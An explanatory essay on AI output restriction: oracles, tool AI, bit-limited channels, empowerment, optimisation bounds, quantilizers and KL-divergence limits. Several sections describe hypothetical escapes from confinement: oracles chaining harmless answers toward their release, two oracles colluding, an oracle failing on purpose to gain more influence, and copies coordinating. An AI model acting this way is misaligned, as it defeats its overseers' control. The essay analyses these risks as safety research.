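# Does restricting an AI's outputs limit its effects on the world?

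## What it means to restrict an AI's channels and to limit its reach

Output restriction is an approach to AI safety in which designers limit a powerful system's outputs but not its intelligence. They narrow its action channels, the routes by which its outputs can affect anything outside it. Action channels include a text box, a tool that sends email, and a light that shows green for yes and red for no. The best-known proposal for output restriction is the oracle, an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions.

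Much of the appeal of restricting an AI's channels is practical. Engineers know how to cut a cable or filter a menu, but they know far less about how to give a machine harmless goals or confirm that they have done so. However, a person, program or institution that receives an output may act on it, and other people then respond to that action. It is therefore an open question whether restricting the channels also limits the system's causal reach, meaning all the effects it can have through its channels, including the effects of those reactions.

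### From no output to a whole computer

The proposed restrictions can be roughly ordered by how much output they allow. The strictest allows no output channel, and researchers study the AI by examining its internal computations. The AI can still affect the world, because the researchers may act on what they find. The next strictest allows a single bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat the yes-or-no machine as the extreme case of a low-bandwidth oracle, their term for an AI that can only pick from a fixed list of permitted answers. Their example of a longer list is the companies on a stock exchange, where the implicit question is whose shares will do best over the coming week. Designers can vet such a list entry by entry, or they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm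 and allow only shorter ones.

Free text is a much wider channel. Nobody can vet every possible paragraph in advance, and a paragraph can hold instructions, arguments or computer code. Still, text has no effect until someone reads it or a program runs it.

Tool calls let a model's output take effect without a person reading it first. A tool is a function that a model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, and Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, defines an agent's possible actions by the tools available to it. ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, gives it a browser and a password, or lets it run code with the right access tokens. Tools range from narrow ones, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, to general ones, such as one that moves and clicks the mouse, which lets the model do more or less whatever a person at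 the keyboard could.

This scale orders restrictions by how many different outputs a system can produce, which is not quite the same as how directly it acts. A payment tool with ten approved payees and one fixed amount allows far fewer outputs than a text box, but each output moves money without anyone else having to act.

Developers have been giving AI systems wider channels. Stein tracked 177,436 public tools built between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting models to outside software. Over that period, the share of downloads going to tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%, mostly because of general tools for operating browsers and computers. Downloads are only a stand-in for use. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the same shift in research systems,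 from fixed function calls to executable code, computer interfaces and robot control.

### A foundation with 1,024 proposals

Suppose a foundation has 1,024 research proposals and money for one. People wrote and numbered the proposals before the AI saw them. The AI reads them all and names a number. A filter discards anything that is not a number on the list, so the foundation receives no reasons, ranking or second choice. The foundation then funds that proposal.

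Naming one of the 1,024 proposals takes 10 bits, equivalent to ten yes-or-no answers, because 1,024 is 2^10. In general, k bits can specify one of 2^k options. Limiting the AI to this choice is a severe restriction by the standards of current systems, because it cannot write its own proposal, change a budget or send the staff a message.

The set-up combines two cases that Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss separately: an oracle that picks a research project for funding, and a question with 1,024 possible answers. In their funding case, the foundation also pays for a second project, chosen at random. Without a second project for comparison, nobody could tell whether the AI had picked well, so nobody could reward it for doing so.

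### Everything the AI affects lies downstream of its output

A causal model helps show exactly where the AI's influence can go. It is a graph of variables and arrows, with a rule for each variable, that can be used to work out what happens if someone sets a variable by hand. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a gas grill. The knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If someone ignores the knob, pours in kerosene and lights a low flame, this intervention replaces the rule for the flame and leaves every other rule unchanged. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays where the knob had set it. Changes to the flame spread only to its descendants, the variables that lie downstream of it along the arrows.

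The foundation's case gives a graph that is just as small:

AI's computation (A) → output (O) → grant (G) → laboratory's work (L) → results in the world (W)

Other arrows come in from the side, such as one from the foundation's budget to the grant, but only one arrow leaves A, and it goes to O. Suppose a clerk overrules the machine and types in 417. In the model, this cuts the arrow from A to O and sets O to 417. The grant, the laboratory's work and the results all follow from 417, whatever the AI computed. Because the AI has no effect on anything outside it once O is fixed, everything it affects must be a descendant of O.

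Confinement does achieve that, but nothing more. The descendants of O are determined by how foundations, laboratories and markets work, not by how many descendants the designer includes in the causal diagram.

Reducing the number of possible values of O also usually removes few of the arrows from it. An arrow disappears only if all the remaining values would always have the same effect on the thing it points to. If all 1,024 laboratories would have bought the same centrifuge from the same supplier, for example, the AI's choice among them no longer affects that supplier. But among 1,024 distinct research projects, at least two will usually differ in their effect.

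All of this assumes a perfect box, with no leaks. Real machines draw current and give off heat and radio noise, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that the usual model of an agent with well-defined action and observation channels is unrealistic for systems that are physically part of the world they act on. Armstrong and O'Rourke still assume a perfect box, which is the right assumption here because leaks would only add to the paths that already run through O.

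### Open and closed worlds

Logicians use the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that whatever a list leaves out does not exist. Passengers read a railway timetable this way, concluding that there is no train at 3:15 if none is listed. People don't read a birdwatcher's notebook this way, because a page with no heron on it may only mean that the birdwatcher was looking the other way.

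Causal graphs follow the timetable convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaving out an arrow is a substantive claim that one variable does not directly influence another. Modellers also assume that whatever they leave out stays fixed at values that keep the model's rules true. For example, the grill's flame needs oxygen, but the model has no variable for oxygen because there is normally enough of it.

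A causal graph can leave out the bank that carries the foundation's money to the laboratory and still be right about the laboratory. This is because whether one variable affects another "directly" depends on which variables the modeller chose to include. But if the graph leaves out a separate branch of effects, it gives no information about that branch. For example, the winning team might hire away a rival's best engineer, or a company might change its plans after a newspaper reports the grant, and a graph with no variables for the rival or the company would not include these effects. A closed-world model is a causal model that someone treats as if it listed every variable and path that matters. An open world is a setting in which nobody has listed some of those variables and paths, and a proof about the graph covers only the ones the designer included.

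### Extent, size and steering

"Limiting the AI's effects" can mean limiting at least three different things. The first is extent, which is what the output affects at all. A supermarket chain that switches to paler ink on its receipts affects millions of people, but hardly any of them will care. The second is size, which is how much difference the output makes to the things it affects. Someone who steps on another person's glasses affects only one person, but much more seriously. The third is steering, which is how precisely the system can choose which outcome comes about. A passenger who pulls the emergency cord on a train affects everyone on board, but can only stop the train, not send it to a different town.

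A restriction can easily reduce one of steering, extent and size without reducing the others. Pulling the emergency cord allows almost no steering, but its extent is the whole train, and the size of its effect may be enormous for a passenger on the way to surgery. A $50 cap on a payment tool limits the size of each payment but not who receives it. An email tool that reaches only one office limits the extent of the first step, but people there can forward the emails, and the system keeps all the steering that free text allows.

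In the foundation's case, the menu sharply limits the AI's steering. The AI can choose only one of 1,024 possible grants and cannot ask for anything in between. But the grant is as large as it would have been if the AI had chosen from two proposals or a million. The size of the choice's effect is the difference between what happens now and what would have happened had the money gone elsewhere, and no property of the channel determines that difference.

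Existing scales for AI agents tend to combine these quantities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents by causal impact, and class an agent as "minor" if it has a limited set of actions or if its actions have only limited effects. By this definition, a controller with one button that opens the floodgates of a dam is minor because its set of actions is limited, even though its effects are large. They also mention a possible measure called empowerment, which tracks how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. This is closer to steering, and the one-button controller would score low on it however much water it released.

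Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate an agent lower when its effects on the outside world must pass through human intermediaries. They contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with a system that executes trades worth millions. They offer this only as a rule of thumb, and it seems a reasonable one, because a person can refuse a bad trade. But if the client follows every recommendation, the adviser has the same effect on the market as a system that executes the trades itself, just a few minutes later.

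### Oracles and tools

People who proposed restricted channels knew early on that answers have effects. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the oracle as one way to control a superintelligent system and found that even this narrow approach raises considerable difficulties. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, considers allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". An oracle would then need much longer to talk its way out of confinement, although each further question would give it another chance to pass on part of a hidden message. The paper concedes that the limit does not stop an oracle from steering human development through the content of its answers.

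Proponents argued for oracles by comparing them with autonomous AIs. Confinement removes an oracle's physical escape routes, and developers can add other safeguards. There is also a clever political argument. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about which values to build into an autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

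Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought in 2012 that this framing missed a better option. The text reproduced as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* uses Google Maps as its example, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky split such software into two steps. In the first, the program calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. In the second, an "agent" carries out the action, whereas a "tool" displays it along with its likely consequences. Karnofsky understood an oracle to be an agent trapped in a box, and thought a tool would need no box because it would have no goal to advance by trickery.

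Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) criticizes the second step. To display a plan usefully, a program has to model the user and choose among possible explanations based on what they will lead the user to believe, which is already a choice among effects on a person. For hard problems, the user may also have no way to check the result. If the machine recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people would have to trust the recommendation. Yudkowsky calls the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English" until someone turns it into mathematics.

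Everitt and colleagues report another objection, raised by Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, who worried that people would not be able to resist giving a tool more and more to do, especially when several organisations were competing. Even if every part stayed a tool, the whole system might come to behave like an agent. Gwern added, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people can misuse a tool or oracle that is safe in itself. In response to the point about competition, Steve Byrnes argued in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that society will have to agree on a limit somewhere, and that a rule allowing general AIs only to put pixels on a screen is at least simple enough for outsiders to audit. His argument assumed that oracles were honest, and he noted in 2022 that the post no longer matched his thinking. One commenter objected that people who are technically in the loop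 may make little difference in practice.

Judging by Stein's figures, the incentive argument has held up, but researchers are still pursuing the oracle idea. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work tried to contain an already fully formed superintelligence. They propose instead to train a predictor so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences about outcomes. This addresses why the system gives the answers it does, but not where those answers go afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out an earlier version of the design, had already acknowledged that a system that only answers questions affects the world through its users' decisions.

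### Two opposing theses

One position is that any useful channel lets an AI have far-reaching effects. If a foundation asks an AI which proposal to fund, but would fund the same one whatever the AI named, it has no use for the AI. If the answer is useful, someone acts differently because of it, and no limit on the channel restricts the consequences of that action. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept the core of this argument, writing that even in a perfect box "the AI can affect the world through its answers".

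The opposing position is that an AI cannot do much if it can output only a few bits or if its outputs must pass a check. A system that can only name one of 1,024 proposals cannot carry out a scheme that is not among them. If elaborate harm takes elaborate instructions, a short message cannot contain them. Longer outputs can go through a verifier, a person or program that checks each one against a stated criterion before it takes effect. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar intuition. Their safety argument covers harms that would take many coordinated errors and so could not plausibly happen by chance, and a guardrail withholds any answer whose predicted risk of harm is too high.

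Armstrong and O'Rourke hold a version of both positions. They use "safe" to mean that the oracle does not get out. They model the danger as an output that would lead to its release, and make sure that no such output is on the list. That guarantee does not cover what the funded laboratory goes on to do.

Some of the disagreement is about words. People who say that a channel reaches far are mostly talking about extent, and people who say that ten bits cannot do much are mostly talking about steering. Both can be right about the same foundation. They do disagree about whether a choice among a few harmless-looking options can make an enormous difference, and whether anyone can vouch that all 1,024 options are as harmless as they look.

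## What a limit on the number of bits guarantees

The claim that an AI cannot do much with ten bits rests partly on arithmetic that holds however intelligent the AI is. The arithmetic limits how much the AI can steer outcomes and, under some conditions, the probability of a disaster. Neither limit removes the need to know what the permitted outputs would cause.

### Counting the options

An AI with a k-bit channel can send one of 2^k outputs. If the rest of the world stays fixed, each output leads to one probability distribution over possible futures, so the AI can choose among at most 2^k distributions. If it picks its output at random, the result is a weighted average of these distributions, and no event is more likely under the average than under the distribution that most favours it. A more capable AI may be better at predicting what each output leads to, but it has the same distributions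 to choose from.

The foundation's AI can choose among 1,024 grants. Suppose it wanted a particular engineer to be running a particular company in exactly six years. It could make this likely only if one of those grants happened to have that effect. An AI that could write emails would have many more ways to try.

The count has to include everything about the output that a receiver can notice. If the AI may stay silent, silence is one more output. If the AI can choose which of 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) to send a 10-bit number in, and someone notes the minute, the channel carries 20 bits rather than 10.

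*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the same count to a language model's tool calls. A software gate compares each call with a list of declared capabilities, such as reading a file or contacting a server, and refuses everything else. With ten capabilities on the list, the gate has eleven possible results, including refusal, so each call carries at most log2(11) bits, or about 3.5. Eight calls in a row allow 11^8 sequences, about 210 million, which is few enough for a computer to check them all. But this counts only the type of call. If a permitted call also contains text the model wrote, such as a web address or the body of an email, there are far more than eleven possible results.

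### Empowerment

Some outputs may lead to the same place, so an AI can have less control than the number of its outputs suggests. Information theorists describe a channel by its capacity, the largest number of bits per use that a receiver can reliably recover from it. AI researchers apply the same idea to the channel that runs from an agent's actions to the later state of the world, and they call its capacity empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, trace the concept to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005. Their example is a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can reach more places. In symbols:

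empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions and S is what the agent observes afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Mutual information cannot exceed the number of bits in A, so a k-bit channel gives at most k bits of empowerment, and often fewer. For example, if only four laboratories wrote all 1,024 proposals, the AI has at most two bits of control over which laboratory gets the money.

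Empowerment also depends on the state of what the agent acts on. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) gives the example of a pendulum with a weak motor. The motor can produce only a few distinguishable futures when the pendulum hangs straight down, but when the pendulum stands upright, small pushes from the same motor can send it along many different paths.

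Tiomkin and colleagues also found that capacity does not grow without limit as the control signal gets longer. In the linear systems they studied, only the most recent part of the signal had much effect on the later state, because the effects of earlier pushes gradually faded. Some effects of a grant may fade in the same way, but others, such as a new company or a published discovery, may not, and the result gives no reason to expect that they will.

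Empowerment still measures how much an agent can steer its effects, not how large those effects are. The controller with one button for the floodgates has at most one bit of empowerment, even though it can cause a flood.

### Why optimisation cannot grow with distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proved in 2022 that an AI's steering cannot become more precise as its effects spread. He measured steering in "bits of optimisation". In his example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips and shakes the box so that the marble ends up in one of the four lowest slots. Cutting 16 possibilities to four means halving them twice, which is two bits of optimisation.

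The general measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions. One is the distribution P that results when the AI chooses. The other is a reference distribution R, which describes what would have happened without the AI's deliberate choice:

D(P || R) = sum over all x of P(x) × log2( P(x) / R(x) )

For the marble, each of the four low slots has probability 1/4 under P and 1/16 under R. The ratio is four, and log2(4) is two.

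The proof compares one stage of the causal chain with the next. Let X be the AI's output and Y the grant, and write D(X) for the divergence between the two distributions of X. The divergence for the pair splits in two ways:

D(X, Y) = D(X) + D(Y given X)

D(X, Y) = D(Y) + D(X given Y)

The foundation treats the number 417 the same way whether the AI or a lottery produced it. The rule that leads from X to Y is therefore the same in both cases, so D(Y given X) is zero. Divergences are never negative, so D(X given Y) is at least zero. Together, these facts give D(Y) ≤ D(X). The same argument applies to the step from the grant to the laboratory's work, and to the step from that work to the results in the world.

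Suppose the reference is a fair lottery among the 1,024 proposals. If the AI names number 417, its output diverges from the reference by ten bits. If the foundation always follows the AI, the grant also diverges by ten bits. If it follows the AI half the time and otherwise draws a proposal at random, the divergence at the grant falls to about four bits, and nothing that happens later can raise it.

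Information theorists already knew this result, which appears in Cover and Thomas's standard textbook as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. Tidy rooms become untidy, and precise plans tend to become less precise, unless someone keeps working on them.

The proof requires the AI's output to be the only difference between the two cases, but an AI that observes the world also makes its output depend on what it sees. For example, a thermostat in a place where half the days are cold turns the heating on half the time, just as a coin flip would, so its outputs alone show no optimisation. But the thermostat keeps the room comfortable every day, whereas a coin flip would do so only half the time. Comparing the thermostat with the coin separately for cold days and warm days accounts for this, and gives one bit of optimisation on each. If the reference treats all k-bit outputs as equally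 likely, the total still cannot exceed k bits.

### Compared with what?

The theorem holds for any reference distribution, but the number of bits depends heavily on which one the designer chooses. One reader illustrated the theorem with an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, so a player can send 36 million bits in an hour. Anything a perfect player could reliably cause in that hour, even something as strange as every character in the game dropping dead at once, must therefore already have had at least a 1 in 2^36,000,000 chance of happening.

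Another reader objected that this assumes the game would receive random key presses without the player, when in fact it would receive none. If the reference is an idle keyboard, any key press has a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. The result seemed trivial to this reader with random key presses as the reference, because each possible sequence of keys would have some chance of occurring anyway, and whatever it causes would have at least that chance too. The discussion produced one suggested compromise, a statistical model of how an instinctive player would press the keys. Another commenter thought the choice of reference was outside the scope of Wentworth's current work, and compared it to the question of where probabilities come from in statistical mechanics.

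The foundation faces the same problem. Without the AI, a committee would presumably have chosen which proposal to fund. If the committee had only a one-in-a-million chance of funding proposal 417, the AI applies about 20 bits of optimisation by naming it, even though its message contains only ten bits. If the committee would never have funded it, the optimisation is infinite. It would be ten bits if the foundation would otherwise have chosen by fair lottery, but the foundation had no plans to do that.

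A designer can actually run the lottery, however. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's funding case, the foundation also pays for a randomly chosen project. That second grant is a draw from the uniform reference, and people can watch what happens to it. This would teach them about common problems but not very rare ones.

One reader tested how reassuring the theorem is by imagining someone who sends a few lines of code to a remote server, where the code starts a superintelligence that optimises the whole world. By Wentworth's measure, the sender has applied only a small amount of optimisation, because a few lines are not so hard to produce by chance. The reply was that this is correct, but that the sender cannot also choose the superintelligence's goal, because that would take more bits.

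The reply is right about steering. The theorem covers only the optimisation that the sender adds, not the work of a capable machine already at the receiving end. But people living in the optimised world might not care much that the sender didn't choose the details.

### The selection bound

Anyone deciding whether to switch on such an AI would want to know the probability of a disaster, which bits of optimisation do not give directly. A limit on the number of outputs does bound it. Let p be the probability of harm if someone drew one of the 2^k outputs at random, with equal chances. Then p is the average risk across all the outputs. The AI can do no worse than to pick the riskiest output, and the risk of that output cannot exceed the risks of all the outputs added together. The sum is the average times the number of outputs, so:

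P(harm) ≤ 2^k × p

With ten bits and a reference risk of one in a billion, the probability of harm is at most about one in a million. This bound assumes nothing about the AI's goals or honesty. It also holds for an AI that knows more about the world than anyone else, because the same reasoning applies separately to every possible state of the world.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies this argument to a different problem, in statistics. Analysts often choose their next test after seeing earlier results from the same data. This can produce false findings, because the data have influenced the choice of test. But if the earlier results fit into k bits, they can lead the analyst to at most 2^k different tests. If each test would mislead with probability at most β when chosen in advance, the chosen test misleads with probability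 at most 2^k × β.

In the foundation's case, 2^k × p is the expected number of dangerous proposals on the list. An AI that wants to cause harm and can recognise a dangerous proposal will succeed if the list contains at least one.

The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the vetting. If the vetters let through one dangerous proposal in every 10,000, a list of 1,024 contains about 0.1 dangerous proposals on average, and a hostile AI has at most about a 10% chance of finding one. If they let through one in 1,000, the average is slightly above one, and the bound no longer limits the AI's chance of finding one. At that rate, if the vetters' mistakes are independent, the list will contain at least one dangerous proposal 64% of the time. A random choice from the same list would be dangerous only 0.1% of the time.

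Shortening the list helps, because removing half the proposals at random halves the expected number of dangerous ones and gives the vetters twice as long to examine each remaining proposal. But the vetters could not confirm a risk as low as one in a billion by testing, because that would take about three billion trials without a disaster. They would need some other reason to believe the proposals are harmless, such as an understanding of what each project does.

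Without such an understanding, even a one-bit limit can fail to prevent a disaster. Suppose an engineer connects the AI's yes-or-no answer to a switch, and "yes" causes a disaster. A random answer would cause the disaster half the time, so p is 1/2. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 = 1, and the AI can always cause the disaster by answering "yes".

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a type of agent called a quantilizer, which builds a similar limit into how it makes decisions. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by how well they are expected to serve its goal and picks at random from the best ones. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

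Choosing from the top tenth makes any given action at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So if some actions do harm that the designer forgot to mention in the goal, the expected harm is also at most ten times as high as under the base distribution. In general, a q-quantilizer multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q, which is 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The factor 2^k in the selection bound comes from the same reasoning.

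*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if a large heap of apples contains only one rotten apple, a random choice is very likely to be safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. If the heap has a million apples, a 0.001-quantilizer picks at random from the best-looking thousand, so its chance of getting the rotten one is at most one in a thousand. An agent that always takes the best-looking apple has no such protection, because the rotten one may look the best.

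Taylor also proved that if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, no other strategy does better at the stated goal than this one. *when to use quantilization* explains that the largest ratio matters because a strategy that makes some action much more likely than it was under the base distribution is vulnerable if the hidden cost lies in that action. Agents that trade off their goal against a penalty for unusual actions have the same weakness, because they also tend to settle on a single action.

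The foundation's AI is nearly a quantilizer. People wrote the proposals, so the list is a sample from the distribution of what people propose, and picking the best of 1,024 is roughly what a quantilizer does with q set to 1/1,024. One critic of quantilizers argued more generally that a perfect optimiser limited to k bits can do about as well as a quantilizer. A computer can list random samples from the base distribution in a fixed order, and about k bits are enough to give the position of one that ranks in the top 1/2^k. Since MIRI's researchers had already decided that restricting an AI's outputs was not enough, the critic concluded that quantilizers must fail as well.

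The k bits are equivalent to a quantilizer only if they point to a sample from the same base distribution. Using ten bits to choose among ordinary research proposals is much safer than using them to choose among random computer programs connected to a power grid. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem when it asks where "trusted" distributions come from.

Imitating people may not provide one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an AI system that stays close to a base policy, a model trained to predict how a trusted person would act. In situations that are rare in its training data, the model has too little evidence to rule out strange actions, so it gives them a meaningful probability. A system that stays close to the model can therefore take actions that the trusted person might never take. In the selection bound, this means p is higher for the model than for the person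 it imitates.

The factor of 1/q applies if the goal leaves out only costs. *when to use quantilization* compares this with two other cases. If the hidden costs have a known maximum, it may be best to pursue the goal as well as possible. If hidden benefits and hidden costs can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because ordinary actions may be acceptable on average only because large benefits balance large harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. According to the post, this last case is the right model for fully general tasks, whose actions can have complicated effects far into the future. The bound on the probability of harm still holds there, because probabilities cannot cancel out, but the bound on the overall outcome does not.

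### A limit on average drift is much weaker

A designer who cannot write a list of permitted outputs might limit the KL divergence instead. Developers often do something similar when they train language models by reinforcement learning, adding a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour. A limit on KL divergence allows much more harm than a limit on the number of permitted outputs, even though both can be measured in bits.

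Let q now be the probability of harm when the AI chooses, and p the probability under the reference. Sort all outcomes into "harm" and "no harm". By the same argument as in Wentworth's theorem, this sorting cannot increase the divergence, so if the limit is k bits:

q × log2(q/p) + (1 − q) × log2( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ k

The part of the left-hand side that does not involve p is never lower than −1, because the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event is at most one bit. The part with 1 − p is never negative, so dropping it is safe. What remains is q × log2(1/p) − 1 ≤ k, which gives:

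q ≤ (k + 1) / log2(1/p)

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) prove this inequality in *Learners that Use Little Information* to show that a learning algorithm that takes little information from its data will not be badly misled by it. They also give an example in which the two sides become equal in the limit, so the inequality cannot be improved much in general.

The difference from the selection bound is very large. For a reference risk of one in a billion, the two limits compare as follows:

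| Bits allowed | Risk with at most 2^k equally likely outputs | Risk with KL divergence of at most k bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a billion | 6.7% |
| 10 | about 1 in a million | 37% |
| 20 | about 1 in a thousand | 70% |
| 30 | no limit | no limit |

This is because KL divergence is an average, so a system can behave exactly like the reference most of the time and use its whole allowance of bits on the remaining cases. A system that causes the one-in-a-billion disaster 36% of the time, and otherwise imitates the reference, stays within ten bits. A list of 1,024 equally likely outputs rules this out, because no output can become more than 1,024 times as likely as it was.

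Even a tiny drift can matter if some outcomes are bad enough. A model that goes from taking an action once in a billion responses to once in a thousand has drifted by only about 0.02 bits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies what this means for training. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise it. If errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore, a model can earn a higher reward for the same KL divergence by exploiting larger errors less often. Training will not necessarily find such a strategy, and a reward with an upper limit prevents the problem. Still, a small divergence alone does not guarantee that the expected harm is small.

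### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their low-bandwidth oracle for the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent AI that gets the highest possible reward if it escapes. Only the list of permitted answers, L, prevents its escape, because the list contains no output that would lead to the AI's release.

The list also defines part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. In their stock-market example, the oracle names a company and the operators wait a week to see how every share on the list performs. If the company comes in at rank r, the reward is:

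R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies on the list. The best-performing share earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. The operators don't have to state the question if the oracle is intelligent enough to work out what they will reward.

The reward has to be episodic, meaning that the oracle chooses each answer only to maximize the reward for that answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but together lead to its release. The list cannot prevent this, because every answer in the series is on it.

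The same thing can happen with two oracles. Suppose the designers are confident any message of up to five bits is safe, but they want an answer to a question with 1,024 options. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 possible answers, and the designers may have checked all of them. But nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs, and two answers that are safe separately can be harmful together, just as bleach and ammonia are ordinary cleaning products but produce a toxic gas when mixed.

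The two oracles also have a reason to cooperate. Each could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if the operators released them after reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend that the operators check the first oracle's answer, give the reward and shut that oracle down before starting the second. If the first oracle can earn its reward only by giving a correct half of the answer, it has no reason to supply half of any other message.

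This requires a question whose parts people can check separately, and the foundation's question can't be checked that way. The first five bits of a proposal's number show only which block of 32 proposals it belongs to. Nobody can tell whether the best proposal is in that block without knowing which proposal is best. The foundation would have to divide the question differently or trust all ten bits at once.

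### How the allowance grows

If the foundation asks for a 10-bit answer every day, it receives 3,650 bits in a year, enough for about 450 characters of ordinary text, or a short letter.

How much this matters depends on how the answers could cause harm. If each answer is either harmful by itself or not harmful at all, the risks add up, so a limit of one in a million on the risk from each answer keeps the risk over a year to at most about 1 in 2,700. If answers can combine to cause harm, however, the number of possible sequences multiplies by 1,024 each day. Suppose a random sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm. After three answers there are more than a billion possible sequences, so the selection bound no longer gives any protection.

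Dwork and colleagues found the same growth in data analysis, where the lengths of all the earlier outputs add up and the total goes into the exponent. One of their remedies is to reveal very little each time. An analyst who checks a result against a protected data set usually learns only that the result holds up, which is a single bit, and gets a more informative answer only when the check fails. Because a long run of "holds up" answers can be described briefly, the analyst can ask many questions before reaching the limit. An oracle's operators could copy this only if most of its answers were as predictable, but people usually consult an oracle for answers they don't already expect.

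Quantilizers have a similar weakness, and MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer that trades shares for one day makes any action at most ten times as likely as it would be for an ordinary trader. If it chooses independently each day for ten days, it can make a particular sequence of trades ten billion times as likely. Each day's trading may look normal even though no ordinary trader would have made the whole sequence.

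Operators can also give an oracle extra bits of influence without noticing. In one proposal for a safer oracle, the system may answer only after it has proved to a simple checking program that no answer is more than c times as likely as it would be under a fixed default distribution. Each doubling of c makes this easier to prove and gives the oracle one more bit of influence. If the oracle fails to produce an answer, the operators may be tempted to double c and try again. But an oracle whose goals extend to later attempts could fail on purpose until c is large enough to achieve them.

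Bits also add up across copies that run at the same time. A thousand copies that each give one 10-bit answer send 10,000 bits in total. Copies of the same model might be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, since each could work out what the others would do. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat one oracle with a reward spread over many questions as similar to many oracles with one question each, so shutting down each copy after its answer is not enough if the answers can still combine. If a thousand foundations each used a copy to choose a grant, each would see only its own ten bits and would have little reason to work out the total.

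## How a short message can have a large effect

Limiting how many bits an AI can output limits how precisely it can steer events. How close the AI gets to that limit depends on what it knows about the world, and how large its effects are depends on what the receiver can do with the message. For example, ten bits can be enough to open a lock, though the same bits may be almost useless in another setting.

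### What an AI gains by looking first

Wentworth, who proved that steering cannot become more precise with distance, also conjectured that observing N bits of information about the world before acting lets an agent apply at most N additional bits of optimisation.

This measure differs slightly from the earlier one. The agent receives a random goal and acts on it, and the number of bits of optimisation is how much someone could then learn about the goal from the outcome alone. If the agent has no control, they would learn nothing. The measure is much like empowerment, except that the agent can observe before it chooses an action.

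Wentworth's first example uses the logical rule XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. A hall light with a switch at each end can work this way, so that it is on when the switches are in different positions. Suppose the far switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a person at the near end can see neither that switch nor the light. Whatever they do, the light has a 50% chance of ending up on, so they apply zero bits of optimisation. If they observe one bit, the position of the far switch, they can turn the light on or off as they like. This adds one bit of optimisation, as the conjecture predicts.

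However, a channel with a random 50-bit password is a counterexample to the conjecture. The agent sends a guess at the password together with a million-bit message. The channel transmits the message unchanged if the guess is right and outputs zero otherwise. A blind guess succeeds about once in a quadrillion attempts, so an agent that doesn't know the password has on average only about 2^-30 usable bits, or a billionth of a bit. An agent that knows the password can use all million bits, so observing 50 bits adds about a million usable bits.

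A smaller version shows how quickly the gain can build up. Suppose an agent sends a 1,000-bit number, and a hidden bit determines whether only odd or only even numbers get through. An agent that knows the hidden bit can convey 999 bits, while one that doesn't loses half its messages and can convey at most about 500. Observing one bit therefore roughly doubles what the agent can convey. Fifty such doublings would turn a billionth of a bit into about a million bits. The gain isn't always a doubling, though, because the person with the hall light went from zero bits to one, which doubling can't produce.

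The limit on output bits still holds, because the agent with the password has to send its million bits. Its knowledge determines how many of those bits it can use.

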